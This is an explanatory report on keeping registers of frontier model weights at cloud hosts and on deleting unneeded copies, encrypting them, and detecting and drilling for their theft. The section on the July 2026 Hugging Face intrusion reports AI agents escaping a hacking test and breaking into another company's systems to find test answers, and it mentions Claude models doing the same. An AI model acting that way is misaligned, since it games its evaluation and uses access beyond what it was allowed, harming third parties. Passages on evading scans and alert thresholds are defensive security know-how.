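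Most of these vendors are addressing a different problem. Wiz wants to stop customers from running malicious models that they downloaded. Palo Alto Networks adds information from public model sites, such as download counts, but no such information exists for a secret model. A product like this could list a stray copy of a frontier model as an ordinary PyTorch file.

AIROM is easier to examine because its code is public. It recognises GGUF, safetensors, PyTorch and several other formats by their marker bytes and headers, and it can search folders and container images. A host would still have to write software that runs AIROM on every disk and compares the results with the developer's list.

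There appear to be no independent tests of how many weight files any of these products finds, but a host can run its own. It could put 20 files of random weights where real copies tend to turn up, such as in a bucket under a different name, inside a container image, on an unused disk and in an old snapshot. Any files the product misses show the host where it needs another method. If the product finds all 20, the host can be about 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of similar files.

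### What a scan can't reach

Encryption is the most common obstacle because, as AWS notes, a scanner needs permission to use the key. Microsoft's scanner can't read data in Amazon's object storage if the customer manages the key, so a host that follows good security advice by managing its own keys may prevent the scanner from reading its weights. Customers can also exclude disks on purpose. AWS's *AmazonInspector2AgentlessServiceRolePolicy* stops Inspector from using any key with a certain label, so an engineer who adds that label to a key hides every disk encrypted with it from the scan.

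Scans based on snapshots can also miss **local caches**. AWS says that Inspector scans machines once every 24 hours when it works from snapshots, so it can miss a machine that runs for only six hours. Amazon's disk snapshots also cover only network-attached disks, not the fast drives built into some machines, which are a natural place for a cache. A snapshot-based scan might therefore find none of the 120 local caches in the illustrative count. The host would have to search the machines themselves or check the caching settings.

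**Unsupported storage** is easy to overlook because the scan finishes without an error. AWS's *Read Amazon EBS snapshots with EBS direct APIs* says that archived snapshots can't be read block by block. Macie skips Amazon's cheapest archive storage and one of its fastest kinds of storage. Microsoft's scanner covers eight Google Cloud regions and only the standard storage class there. Netskope can classify the contents of Amazon disks but can't analyze access rights or shadow data on them.

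A storage scan won't find weights in a machine's memory, on a backup tape, on an unplugged thumb drive, or in an account that nobody connected to the scanner. Unconnected accounts are the most serious gap, because a forgotten copy is likely to be in an account that the security team has also forgotten.

### Cross-checks from bills, asset lists and key records

Three kinds of record can reveal copies that a scan missed, and the host usually has all of them already.

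| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Storage bills | Accounts that the scanner doesn't cover, and terabytes that nobody can explain | Incremental snapshots and copies on drives built into machines |
| Lists of disks, snapshots and images | Items that the scanner skipped or couldn't open | What is in them |
| Records of key use | Disks and snapshots that someone opened with the weights' key | Unencrypted copies, copies under another key, and copies that nobody has opened |

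The bill is the best place to look for forgotten accounts, because somebody has to pay for them. If the host pays for 53 accounts and has connected 50 to the scanner, the auditor should look at the other three first. Within an account, the auditor can compare the storage on the bill with the storage recorded in the register. A 5 TB difference could be several copies of a model. But another daily snapshot of the build disk would barely change the bill, because it adds only about 5 GB.

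The host can find disks and snapshots the scanner never read by comparing the provider's list with the scanner's results. The host should record why each one was not read and check its contents another way. A report that combines "could not open" and "no weights found" into one result is misleading.

Records of encryption key use are more precise. When Amazon's disk service sends a request to decrypt a disk or snapshot, the request includes its identifier. If the host reserves one key for weights, that key's log is close to a list of the disks where people have opened them, and any identifier missing from the register is worth investigating. If an engineer copied the weights to a disk under a different key, the new disk won't be on the list, but the log should still show that the old key was used to read the original.

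### Who has to run the scan

A developer that rents its own cloud account can scan it, although an account administrator must set up some scanners, such as Microsoft's on Amazon's or Google's cloud. If the host operates the service, the developer normally has no right to search the host's storage, which also contains other customers' data. Only the customer can search storage on its own premises, and only the cloud provider can search the systems underneath its service.

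The developer can supply much of what the host needs: the hashes, the tensor names and shapes, fingerprints it has tested on its own models, and a program that compares them. The host already has the weights, so it learns little from this. The host runs the program without sending out other customers' data, then reports any matches, which accounts, regions and kinds of storage the scan covered, and what it couldn't open.

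Under this arrangement, the developer has to trust the host's report, but the host might leave out an awkward account or not know about it. The developer can ask an independent auditor to compare the list of scanned accounts with the host's bills, and to test the scan by hiding a few files of random weights without telling the staff who run it. Neither task requires permission to read the host's disks, which is safer because anyone with that permission could copy the weights.

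## Keeping a register, limiting copies and deleting the rest

Developers that offer their most advanced models in the European Union can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, reprinted in *AI Act Documents*, asks them to record every copy of the weights in "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored".

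The rule covers unreleased models, which apparently means models whose weights the public can't download, because the chapter's security duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model that anyone can use through a chatbot would still count as unreleased. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, so an unreleased model can become exempt while old copies of it are still in storage.

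The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which refused to sign in July 2025, is not listed. It later signed an EU code, but PPC Land points out that this was a different one.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed as developers, and the chapter commits each signatory to protect its own models. Anthropic therefore has to account for copies of Claude on Amazon's machines, although it may not be able to see them. A signatory can replace the registry with another measure that provides the same accountability, but must justify the change in a report to the EU's AI Office. Signatories do not have to publish the registry or the full report.

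RAND also asks developers to limit the number of copies. From level 2 upwards, its study recommends centralising copies of the weights, and regulating and monitoring copies across the developer's networks. Without a limit, a developer could keep hundreds of unnecessary copies and still have an accurate register.

A later RAND tool for choosing security controls recommends a central inventory, regular hash checks, and storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices. But the inventory covers "production" models, so a team could reasonably leave out a test copy. The tool also recommends regular backups of weights as a way to help prevent theft, but each backup gives a thief another target.

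### What Anthropic has published about weights at hosts

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how its models would meet the security criteria even when hosted in a partner's environment with different safeguards, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, that it had found specific lists of required controls too rigid and had dropped some of them. The table of planned protections in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sorts them by what a model can do, not by who holds its weights.

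According to the February report, Anthropic uses the cloud providers' own policy tools to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Such tools usually allow or block a request based on who makes it and where the data would go, because they can't identify weights by their content. The restriction should therefore work well in accounts that Anthropic controls, but perhaps not in accounts that a host controls.

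The same report shows that a register would have to cover many places. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. It also supplied a government version of Claude on two Amazon clouds for classified work, where an auditor would presumably need a security clearance.

In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for the security of the machines in them, because it is building its own data centres. It also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027. Those records could form much of a register of copies inside the company, but the goal doesn't cover a host's backup schedule.

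### What goes into a register entry

Each entry should let someone unfamiliar with the system find the copy, decide whether it is still needed and know whom to call. These two examples come from the illustrative host with 120 serving machines and 14 daily snapshots of a build disk.

| Field | Serving cache | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model A, release 3, 8-bit | Model A, release 3, 8-bit |
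| Form | Whole model on each machine's built-in drive | Whole model inside a disk snapshot |
| Location | 40 machines in region 1 | Region 1, snapshot of 3 June |
| Account | Host's serving account | Host's backup account |
| Owner | Head of serving, with a named deputy | Build engineer who set up the disk |
| Purpose | Restarts a failed machine in 2 minutes instead of 20 | None found: the backup schedule included every disk |
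| Key | Region 1 cache key | General backup key, which 30 administrators can use |
| Expiry | Machine shutdown, or seven days after last use | 17 June |
| Last check | 4 June: 38 copies found, two machines away for repair | 4 June: restored and matched by hash |

One entry can cover 40 caches because they share an account, a key and an expiry rule, but each snapshot needs its own because each has its own sharing permissions. Counted this way, the host's 142 places would need 25 entries. The two machines away for repair need a follow-up, since their drives may have left the building with the weights on them.

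The key field holds the name of a key, never the key itself. A thief could still use the register to find the copies, so few people should be able to read all of it. Recording which copy each new one came from also helps, because if someone finds an unencrypted copy, staff can trace everything made from it.

People forget to fill in forms, so software should create most register entries. The program that copies the weights can write the entry first, then label the new disk or file with the entry's number. The large cloud providers let an owner block requests to create storage that lacks a required label, which would stop an engineer from skipping the register by accident. An engineer could still copy the weights onto an existing disk, so the host also has to search for unlisted files.

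The EU code calls for signatories to check at least every six months who may access unreleased weights. The copies need more frequent checks, because with 14-day retention, 13 full sets of snapshots could be created and deleted in that time. Software can compare the register with the provider's lists every night, so people need to investigate only the differences.

### Deciding which copies stay

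The owner of each copy should have to name what would fail without it. "We have always backed up that disk" explains why a copy exists but gives no reason to keep it. For the illustrative host, the decisions might look like this:

| Copies | Decision | Places left |
|---|---|---|
| Object storage in three serving regions | Keep | 3 |
| Recovery copy in a fourth region | Replace with one that only the developer can decrypt | 1 |
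| Local caches on 120 machines | Keep if loading over the network is too slow, otherwise delete | 120 or 0 |
| Three registry copies | Delete, and load from object storage | 0 |
| 14 build-disk snapshots | Delete | 0 |
| Staging copy | Replace with random weights | 0 |

Deleting the registry, snapshot and staging copies would leave the host with weights in 124 places instead of 142, or in four if it can also do without the caches. That removes only 18 places, but they are spread across systems that different teams run for other purposes, where a copy is easiest to forget.

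The host then has to stop the deleted copies from coming back. Four technical limits do most of the work.

1. **Leave model disks out of automatic snapshots.** Excluding disks labelled "weights" fails when someone forgets the label. It is safer to back up only disks with a "back up" label, or to keep weights in an account that has no backup schedule.
2. **Give every cache a time limit.** Instead of waiting for the disk to fill up, the host can delete weights after seven days without use and wipe them when a machine leaves service.
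3. **Load from one guarded source.** If every machine in a region fetches the weights from the same bucket, the host has one list of permissions to maintain and one access log to read. Copying between machines is faster but weakens this control.
4. **Keep weights out of images.** The build process can reject any container image above a size limit or with a recognisable weight file inside. A 50 GB limit would stop a 1 TB model, though not a small one or one that someone had cut into pieces.

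An engineer will sometimes need an exception, for instance to investigate a fault that appears on only one machine. Granting the exception should create a register entry with an expiry date. Otherwise, the exception will remain in place after the fault is fixed.

### How two keys protect a stored copy

Large storage services usually encrypt data with two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The wrapping key stays inside a key service, a guarded system that can use the key without revealing it.

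stored file = weights encrypted with the data key

stored key = data key encrypted with the wrapping key

To store a copy, a program requests a new data key from the key service, which returns it in both readable and encrypted form. The program encrypts the weights with the readable key, erases that key and saves the encrypted key beside the file. To load the weights, a machine sends the encrypted key back to the service, which checks the machine's permission, logs the request and returns the readable key.

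This arrangement avoids sending a terabyte through the key service, since a 256-bit data key is only 32 bytes. It also makes the wrapping key easy to replace, because the service re-encrypts only those 32 bytes. But a new wrapping key doesn't stop a thief who already has the data key. The owner would have to encrypt the weights again with a new data key and delete the old file, but even then the thief could still open any copy taken earlier.

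A host could encrypt all its copies with one data key or use a different key in each location. If it has four locations and a shared key, a thief can take the key from any of the four and the encrypted file from any of the four, so 4 × 4 = 16 combinations work. With separate keys only four work, because the key and the file must come from the same location. Separate keys also show which location a request came from and let the owner destroy one copy's key without losing the other copies. They don't reduce the damage from a successful theft, because every location holds the same model.

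Who controls the wrapping key matters more. AWS and Google Cloud both let customers keep wrapping keys in an outside service, so a developer could hold the key to weights stored on a host's disks.

| Situation | Host controls the wrapping key | Developer controls the wrapping key |
|---|---|---|
| Host's staff copy a stored file | They can open it if they can also use the key | They can't open it without the developer |
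| Developer wants to withdraw the model | It has to ask the host | It can refuse all further requests |
| Developer's key service fails | Nothing changes | New machines can't load the weights |
| Someone uses the key | The host has the record | The developer has the record |
| A machine has already loaded the weights | They are readable on that machine | They are readable on that machine |

The developer should hold the key to a recovery copy, for the reasons the LastPass theft made clear. Who should hold the key to a serving copy depends on whether the developer can run a key service at least as reliable as the host's, because an outage at the developer would stop the host from replacing failed machines.

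Neither choice protects weights in use, since the GPU needs them in readable form and the machine has held the data key to decrypt them. Anyone with full control of the machine can read its memory or save it to a file. Under the EU code, signatories should decrypt weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. That would rule out readable caches on disk and unencrypted snapshots of GPU memory. Signatories should also use confidential computing "as appropriate", which lets the key service require a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running and release the key only to approved software.

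### Whether Anthropic's standard covers its hosts' staff

Loaded weights are readable, so the people who run a host's machines are a possible threat. The dispute over Anthropic's security commitments, which began in November 2025, is about whether its ASL-3 standard covers those people.

Oliver Habryka based his accusation on the policy's promise to protect weights against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres. Habryka argued that an espionage team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's backing, could get physical access to the weights by altering access logs or diverting a new machine, and could then read them from memory without much difficulty. Since the policy made no exception for these companies, he argued, Anthropic was probably in breach.

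Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, without exception, but said he couldn't discuss particular partners. He and a colleague, Holden Karnofsky, also pointed to the May 2025 policy change that excluded "sophisticated insiders". Karnofsky doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft.

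The two sides disagreed most about the word "insider". The policy defined sophisticated insiders as people who have, or could request, access to systems that process weights. Habryka took insiders to mean Anthropic's own staff and estimated that 50 to 100 people fitted the definition, or 2,000 to 3,000 if it included staff at the hosts. Karnofsky thought "insider" naturally covered anyone with authorised access, including people at partners, but didn't believe that thousands of people were authorised to access the weights.

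Karnofsky later narrowed the dispute by clarifying that the exclusion was meant for people authorised to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky didn't know why the policy referred to "systems" instead. Under this reading, the standard would require protection against a data-centre technician without that authorisation. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic is well protected against such people, but Habryka thought this unlikely.

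The remaining question is largely technical. AWS says its servers give its own staff no way to reach customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such hardware. Habryka also cited an Anthropic paper that describes the measures data centres would need to prevent this, most of which are not yet standard practice.

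Habryka's criticism of the wording is convincing, since even Karnofsky couldn't explain it. The claim of a breach is harder to judge because it depends on defences that neither Anthropic nor its hosts have published. Habryka didn't consider the theft likely, and gave about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Karnofsky promised to push for a clearer policy. Three months later, the February 2026 report still defined sophisticated insiders by access to "systems that process model weights", without specifying whose employees count. A developer can avoid this ambiguity in its own register by listing, for each copy, which roles at the host can read it, which can physically access the machine and which can change the permissions.

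### Overwriting, destroying the key and proving deletion

NIST, the US standards agency, revised its guidance on wiping storage media in September 2025. It sorts methods by how hard they make recovery.

| Result | What it prevents | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Recovery with ordinary software | Overwriting all the storage that a user can reach |
| Purge | Recovery even in a well-equipped laboratory | A drive's own erase command, or destroying the encryption key |
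| Destroy | Recovery, and any further use of the drive | Shredding or melting |

Overwriting works poorly in the cloud. A customer writes to a virtual disk and can't choose where the provider stores the data, and solid-state drives often write new data to a fresh spot and leave the old data in place for a while. If an engineer overwrites a 1 TB model on the build disk, earlier snapshots also keep the weights, and the next snapshot may take up another terabyte because nearly every block has changed.

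Destroying the key is usually better for rented storage. Once no copy of the data key exists in readable form and nobody can decrypt the stored one, every file encrypted with it is useless. This includes backups with a locked retention period and untracked copies under the same key. It takes the same effort for one file as for a thousand. But it fails in several situations:

- **Someone made a copy under another key, or with no encryption.** An outside account that re-encrypted a shared snapshot keeps a working copy.
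- **The weights were on the disk before encryption.** NIST warns against relying on key destruction when a drive may have held unencrypted data earlier.
- **A running machine still has the data key.** On Amazon's cloud, a disk already attached to a machine can stay readable after the owner deletes the wrapping key, until someone detaches it.
- **The key still exists somewhere.** An administrator may have exported it, or a backup of the key service may contain it. AWS also imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which an administrator can cancel the deletion.
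- **Other copies need the same key.** If one key protects the serving copies too, nobody will agree to destroy it.

Key destruction also relies on the encryption staying secure for as long as the weights are worth stealing. For drives that the host owns and is about to sell or return, it is sensible to destroy the key and then run the drive's erase command.

The host first stops the backup schedules, replication rules and programs that would make new copies. It then deletes the copies listed in the register and everything made from them. It destroys the keys last, after checking that no remaining copy depends on them, because the developer may need them if a recovery copy turns out to be damaged.

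Some copies have to be kept for a time. A court may order a company to preserve evidence, and investigators of a suspected theft may need the disk left unchanged. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so retired models need protection for decades. A developer can meet such a promise by keeping two encrypted copies itself and having each host delete the rest.

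The UK's voluntary code on AI security, published in January 2025, also covers disposal. According to the summary in TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice*, developers and operators should securely dispose of a model after transferring or sharing ownership. A hosting contract normally transfers no ownership, so on that wording the duty might not apply when the contract ends.

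A host can prove that it deleted particular copies by a particular method on a particular date, but nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere. A useful deletion certificate gives each copy's register number, the method, the person responsible and the date on which any locked backup will expire. Someone other than that person should then try to restore a sample of the deleted copies and use the destroyed keys, and both attempts should fail. The key service's log should also show the deletion. A certificate that mentions only "the model bucket" would cover four of the illustrative host's 142 places.

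### What a developer can require of a host

Frontier developers and their hosts rarely publish their contracts, so outsiders can't tell which of these terms are already common. A developer short of computing power may have to accept weaker terms.

The contract's definition of a copy needs the most care. Confidentiality agreements often let the recipient keep material in routine backups until those backups expire. That exception is harmless for most business documents, but for weights it permits the copies the developer is trying to get rid of. The contract should cover any stored data from which someone could recover all or part of the weights, and name snapshots, caches, saved memory and converted versions.

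| Subject | Term to ask for | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted copies | A list of allowed forms and places, with written approval for anything else | Compare the list with the host's storage records |
| Register | Automatic updates within a day | Create a harmless test copy and see whether it appears |
| People | A list of roles that can read, copy or physically reach the weights | Compare it with actual permissions and door records |
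| Unlisted copies | Notice within 24 hours, even without signs of theft | Review the host's internal incident records |
| Deletion | A deadline for each form, including locked backups and the wait for key deletion | Try to restore a sample |
| Subcontractors | The same terms for any company that stores or repairs the machines | Follow a failed drive from removal to destruction |

A host can't delete locked backups until the lock expires. If the deletion deadline comes sooner, the host can meet it only by destroying the backups' encryption key, so the developer should ask for shorter locks before the first delivery.

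General security certificates are weak evidence that a developer's register lists every copy of a model. According to the February report, Anthropic has broadly tried to align its security programme with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used standards. An auditor working to either standard examines a company's controls and wouldn't normally count copies of a model. The developer needs a separate audit of the register, by someone the hosting provider trusts around other customers' data. The auditor should start from the provider's lists of disks, snapshots and keys and work back to the register, because an audit that starts from the register can only confirm copies already listed.

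If a host has to pay a penalty for every unlisted copy it reports, its engineers have a reason to delete the copy quietly, which would also destroy the evidence of who had read it. Under a better contract, the host pays nothing for a copy it finds and reports within a day, but a large penalty for one that the auditor finds first.

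## Testing whether a theft from a copy would be noticed

A contract can require a host to report a theft within 24 hours, but the host has to notice the theft first. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, which draws on an interview with two of the RAND study's authors, warns that a thief could steal and misuse weights without anyone knowing.

### Five links between a theft and the developer

Five things have to happen before a developer learns of a theft from a host's machines:

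1. A log records the copying.
2. The host keeps the log entry and forwards it to the system that its security staff watch.
3. A rule flags the entry as unusual.
4. Someone reads the alert in time and recognises a possible theft.
5. The host tells the developer.

Any of these can fail. Imperva had a record of the theft for ten months but learned of it from an outsider, and LastPass's security team heard about an alert 18 days after it arrived.

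To stop the copying, someone has to act before the transfer ends, and the transfer may take two hours or less. A later warning is still useful because the developer can replace exposed keys, check its other copies and tell the authorities that someone else may have the model.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the chances that the first four links hold are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The chance that someone at the host notices the theft in time is then:

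0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.30

If there is a 0.5 chance that the host tells the developer in time, the developer's chance of finding out halves to about 0.15. The developer would be unaware of 85% of thefts, although none of the five links looks hopeless by itself. A developer that runs the model in its own cloud account and reads its own alerts doesn't need the last link, so its chance of finding out would be 0.30.

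These figures are invented, but they can show which improvements are worth most.

| Change | Chance that the developer learns in time |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Recording improves from 0.9 to 1.0 | 17% |
| Prompt reading improves from 0.7 to 0.9 | 19% |
| Flagging improves from 0.6 to 0.9 | 23% |
| Alerts also go directly to the developer | 35% |
| All five links improve to 0.9 | 59% |

Direct alerts help so much because they give the developer two ways to find out. If its own staff have a 0.7 chance of reading the alert in time, they miss it 30% of the time. When they do, there is still a 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 chance that the host reads the alert and passes it on. The developer's overall chance of finding out is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.35 ≈ 0.81 for the last two links, up from 0.35.

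### Why the weakest copy matters most

Multiplying the five figures is correct only if each one is the chance that a link holds when the earlier links have held. An auditor who measures each link separately across all of a host's accounts gets different figures, because links tend to fail together. For example, an account that nobody looks after may have no data-access log, no connection to the central monitoring system and nobody to call about an alert.

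In the next example, half of the copies are in well-run accounts and half are in neglected ones. The five links have the same averages as before.

| Link | Well-run accounts | Neglected accounts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log records the copying | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The host keeps and forwards the entry | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A rule flags it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Someone reads the alert in time | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
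| The host tells the developer in time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| All five hold | 65% | 1.4% | 33% |

If thieves chose copies at random, the developer would learn of 33% of thefts, more than twice the earlier estimate. It would learn of only 1.4% of thefts from neglected accounts. The lower figure is a better guide to the danger because thieves may deliberately choose those accounts.

Not every thief can choose which copy to steal. An outsider with one stolen password takes whatever it gives access to, and searching for a better copy creates more log entries. An insider, however, may already know which test machine nobody watches. Better monitoring of the 120 caches in the illustrative count would raise the host's average but would not make a theft from the one staging copy more likely to be noticed.

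One person can also defeat several of the steps needed to detect a theft. An intruder with administrative control may be able to turn off a log, and an insider could be the person who reads the alerts.

### Which links usually hold

The table below gives a rough judgement of whether a theft from each kind of copy would be noticed, based on providers' default settings and the thefts described earlier. Detection at a particular host may be better or worse.

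| Copy | Does a log record the theft? | Does the record reach security staff? | Would a rule flag it? | Would someone act in time? | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object store | Only if the data-access log is on | Usually, once it is on | Only if the rule looks at who is reading and where the data goes | Likely, if a serving team is always on call | Owner of the storage account |
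| Snapshot | Sharing yes, direct reading not by default | Often, in accounts connected to central monitoring | Yes, if the host has a rule for permission changes | Only if someone responds within minutes | Owner of the snapshot |
| Backup | Only if the data-access log is on | Doubtful if another team or company runs the backups | Yes, in an account with almost no other reads | Doubtful | Backup administrators |
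| Cache | Only in the machine's own operating system | Often not, and the record may vanish with the machine | Seldom, except from outgoing traffic | Possible, if the traffic sets off an alert | Operator of the serving machines |
| Image | Permission changes yes, downloads if the registry logs them | Varies | Permission changes yes, downloads seldom | Varies | Owner of the image or registry |
| Test system | Often only in part | Often not | Seldom, because nobody knows what is normal there | Unlikely after the project ends | Project team, if it still exists |

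The last step, telling the developer, depends more on the host than on the kind of copy. Staff who don't realise that a disk held weights might treat the theft as an ordinary incident and not think to call the developer.

### Whether a theft of weights would stand out

Several features of weights favour the defender. A terabyte is a lot of data to move, and disguising it doesn't make it much smaller. Legitimate copying is also rare and predictable. A host copies a model when a new version arrives or when it opens a new region, so staff can put both on a calendar and question any copy that isn't on it.

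A rule about the volume of data read works less well for the object store that supplies the serving machines. If 120 machines each load a 1 TB model once a day, they read 120 TB, and a thief who reads one more terabyte adds less than 1%, which the rule would miss. A rule that allows only the serving machines to read the files would catch the theft.

A thief may also have to take several steps that each create a log entry. If creating, sharing and copying a snapshot each gave the host an independent 30% chance of noticing, the chance of noticing at least one would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In practice the three entries usually go to the same log and the same staff, so if nobody has connected that log to the monitoring system, the host misses all three.

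Cloud providers keep their own records, and LastPass used Amazon's to help confirm what the thief had taken. But customers generally can't watch those records as they come in, so the records are more useful for investigating a theft than for stopping one.

The arguments that a theft would go unnoticed are stronger for copies the host has lost track of. A transfer inside one provider avoids outbound monitoring, a thief with a stolen key looks like an employee, and the data-access log may be turned off. A rule that flags unusual activity also needs a record of normal activity, which nobody will have made for a copy that isn't on the register.

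A patient thief can also stay below a daily limit. Suppose a rule flags any user who sends out more than 100 GB in a day. A thief who takes 50 GB a day gets the whole 1 TB model in 20 days without being flagged. A second rule that flags more than 200 GB over 30 days would catch the thief on the fifth day, when at most a quarter of the model is gone and the host still has time to prevent the theft of the rest.

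A host therefore has a fair chance of noticing a theft from a copy that has its own account, few permitted readers and a full log, but it would mostly need luck to notice a theft from an untracked copy on a build machine's disk.

### How known weight leaks came to light

In the two best-known leaks of restricted weights, strangers found the files on the internet. Meta began offering its LLaMA models to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and a download link appeared on the message board 4chan a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The four models had 118 billion parameters in total, or about 236 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Users soon put copies on other sites, and Meta asked those sites to remove them. CyberScoop reported that someone proposed adding the download link to Meta's own GitHub page.

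If the leaker was an approved researcher, Meta's download log would have shown an authorized download. Better monitoring of downloads would not have helped, because the misuse happened afterwards on a machine Meta didn't control.

The Mistral model also appeared on 4chan, under the name Miqu. The Decoder reports that it attracted attention because it matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests. Users guessed that Mistral had quietly released it, or that an employee or customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. Mistral's chief executive then blamed an early-access customer's employee and described the model as a "quantised (and watermarked)" version, meaning it had lower precision and carried a hidden mark. It isn't publicly known whether the mark helped Mistral identify the customer, or whether either company had noticed anything before the files appeared.

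No later theft of a frontier developer's weights appears to have become public. The public learned from journalists of two somewhat similar incidents at Anthropic in 2026, neither of which is known to have exposed weights. In March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the company had left documents in an unsecured data store. In April, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had used Claude Mythos without permission. They got in through a system for Anthropic's outside vendors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Davies (2026) also describes access through a vendor.

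The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because someone published the weights. A thief who publishes nothing leaves no such evidence, so the public cases are a minimum and can't show how many other thefts there may have been.

### Hugging Face's intrusion in July 2026

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. Hugging Face stores models and datasets for many other organisations, so the incident is a useful case for judging how well a host notices intrusions.

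| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert at OpenAI reveals suspicious activity during an earlier run of the test; on-call staff decide not to stop it |
| 11 July, a Saturday | The agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, a Monday | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to ask about its own data |
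| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort through security signals, and a connection between several of them revealed the break-in. Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, that account acknowledges that several tools produced signals during the attack, but the company did not give the alerts high enough priority or connect them in time.

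The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face made the connection late. The first two links held, but flagging and reading took about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend. A thief copying at one gigabit per second could have taken 27 TB in that time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

There is no public evidence that the agents took private models. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face found that they had reached five customer datasets, an internal database, passwords and keys, and a small number of source-code repositories. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from the database, but the article rightly cautions that this doesn't mean nothing was taken. The company's early assurance about models was only that nobody had tampered with the public ones, while an owner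 of private weights would mainly want to know whether they had been copied.

The incident is also an imperfect guide to weight theft because the agents wanted test answers, which are small. One private file they downloaded was 731 MB, and a 1 TB model is nearly 1,400 times that size. A thief moving a whole model might have set off an alarm sooner.

OpenAI's failures were mostly human. OpenAI says in its technical report that staff who investigated the 27 June alert traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Another alert came on 5 July, after the agents had used a shared service so heavily that it became unavailable. OpenAI shut that service down, but the tests resumed two days later. Senior staff responsible for security incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have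 led to a faster response.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact. If Hugging Face had depended on OpenAI for a warning, it would have waited nine days after the agents got in. A developer is in a similar position when a host has the evidence of a theft. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* describes an earlier incident in which Hugging Face did better, detecting possible access to users' stored secrets and notifying those affected.

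OpenAI also had trouble finding all the models involved. It reported that it had locked down the weights by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another checkpoint from the same family still running with little traffic. It then moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. The company-wide response took six more days to find that checkpoint, which suggests that a complete register would have saved time.

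The news led Anthropic to search its own past tests. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found several Claude models had broken into three organisations, as early as April. When OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, a log kept for only 90 days would have gone back to 22 April, missing the first three weeks of that month.

### A drill with a harmless file

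The most direct way to test the five links is to stage a theft. The developer makes a file of random weights with the same size and format as the real model, and the host stores it in the same account as a real copy, under the same rules. Someone then copies the file to an account the developer controls. The file must never contain the real weights, because an unnoticed drill would then create another untracked copy.

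The host's head of security has to agree to the drill in writing, and the cloud provider's rules may require its permission too. The staff who read alerts should not be told about the drill beforehand, but they need a number to call to ask whether an incident is a drill. Without one, the host might respond to the drill by shutting down a service that customers depend on. The person who answers should confirm that it is a drill only after the staff have reported what they saw.

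The people running the drill note the time at each link. In this invented example, they send out a 1 TB file at one gigabit per second, starting early on a Saturday.

| Time | Event | Share of the file already gone |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 02:10 | Copying begins | 0% |
| Saturday 02:11 | The first entry appears in the log | Under 1% |
| Saturday 02:20 | The entry reaches the monitoring system | 7.5% |
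| Saturday 02:25 | A rule sends an alert | 11% |
| Saturday 04:23 | Copying ends | 100% |
| Monday 09:00 | An analyst reads the alert | 100% |

The first three links worked well, and a person on call could have saved nearly 90% of the file. This host needs someone to read alerts at weekends, and better detection software would not help.

One drill tests only one route, so the host should repeat it for each kind of copy, starting with the kind where it expects detection to be weakest. The drills should include sharing a snapshot within the provider as well as transferring a copy outside it. Spreading a transfer over several weeks tests whether the detection rules add up small amounts of data.

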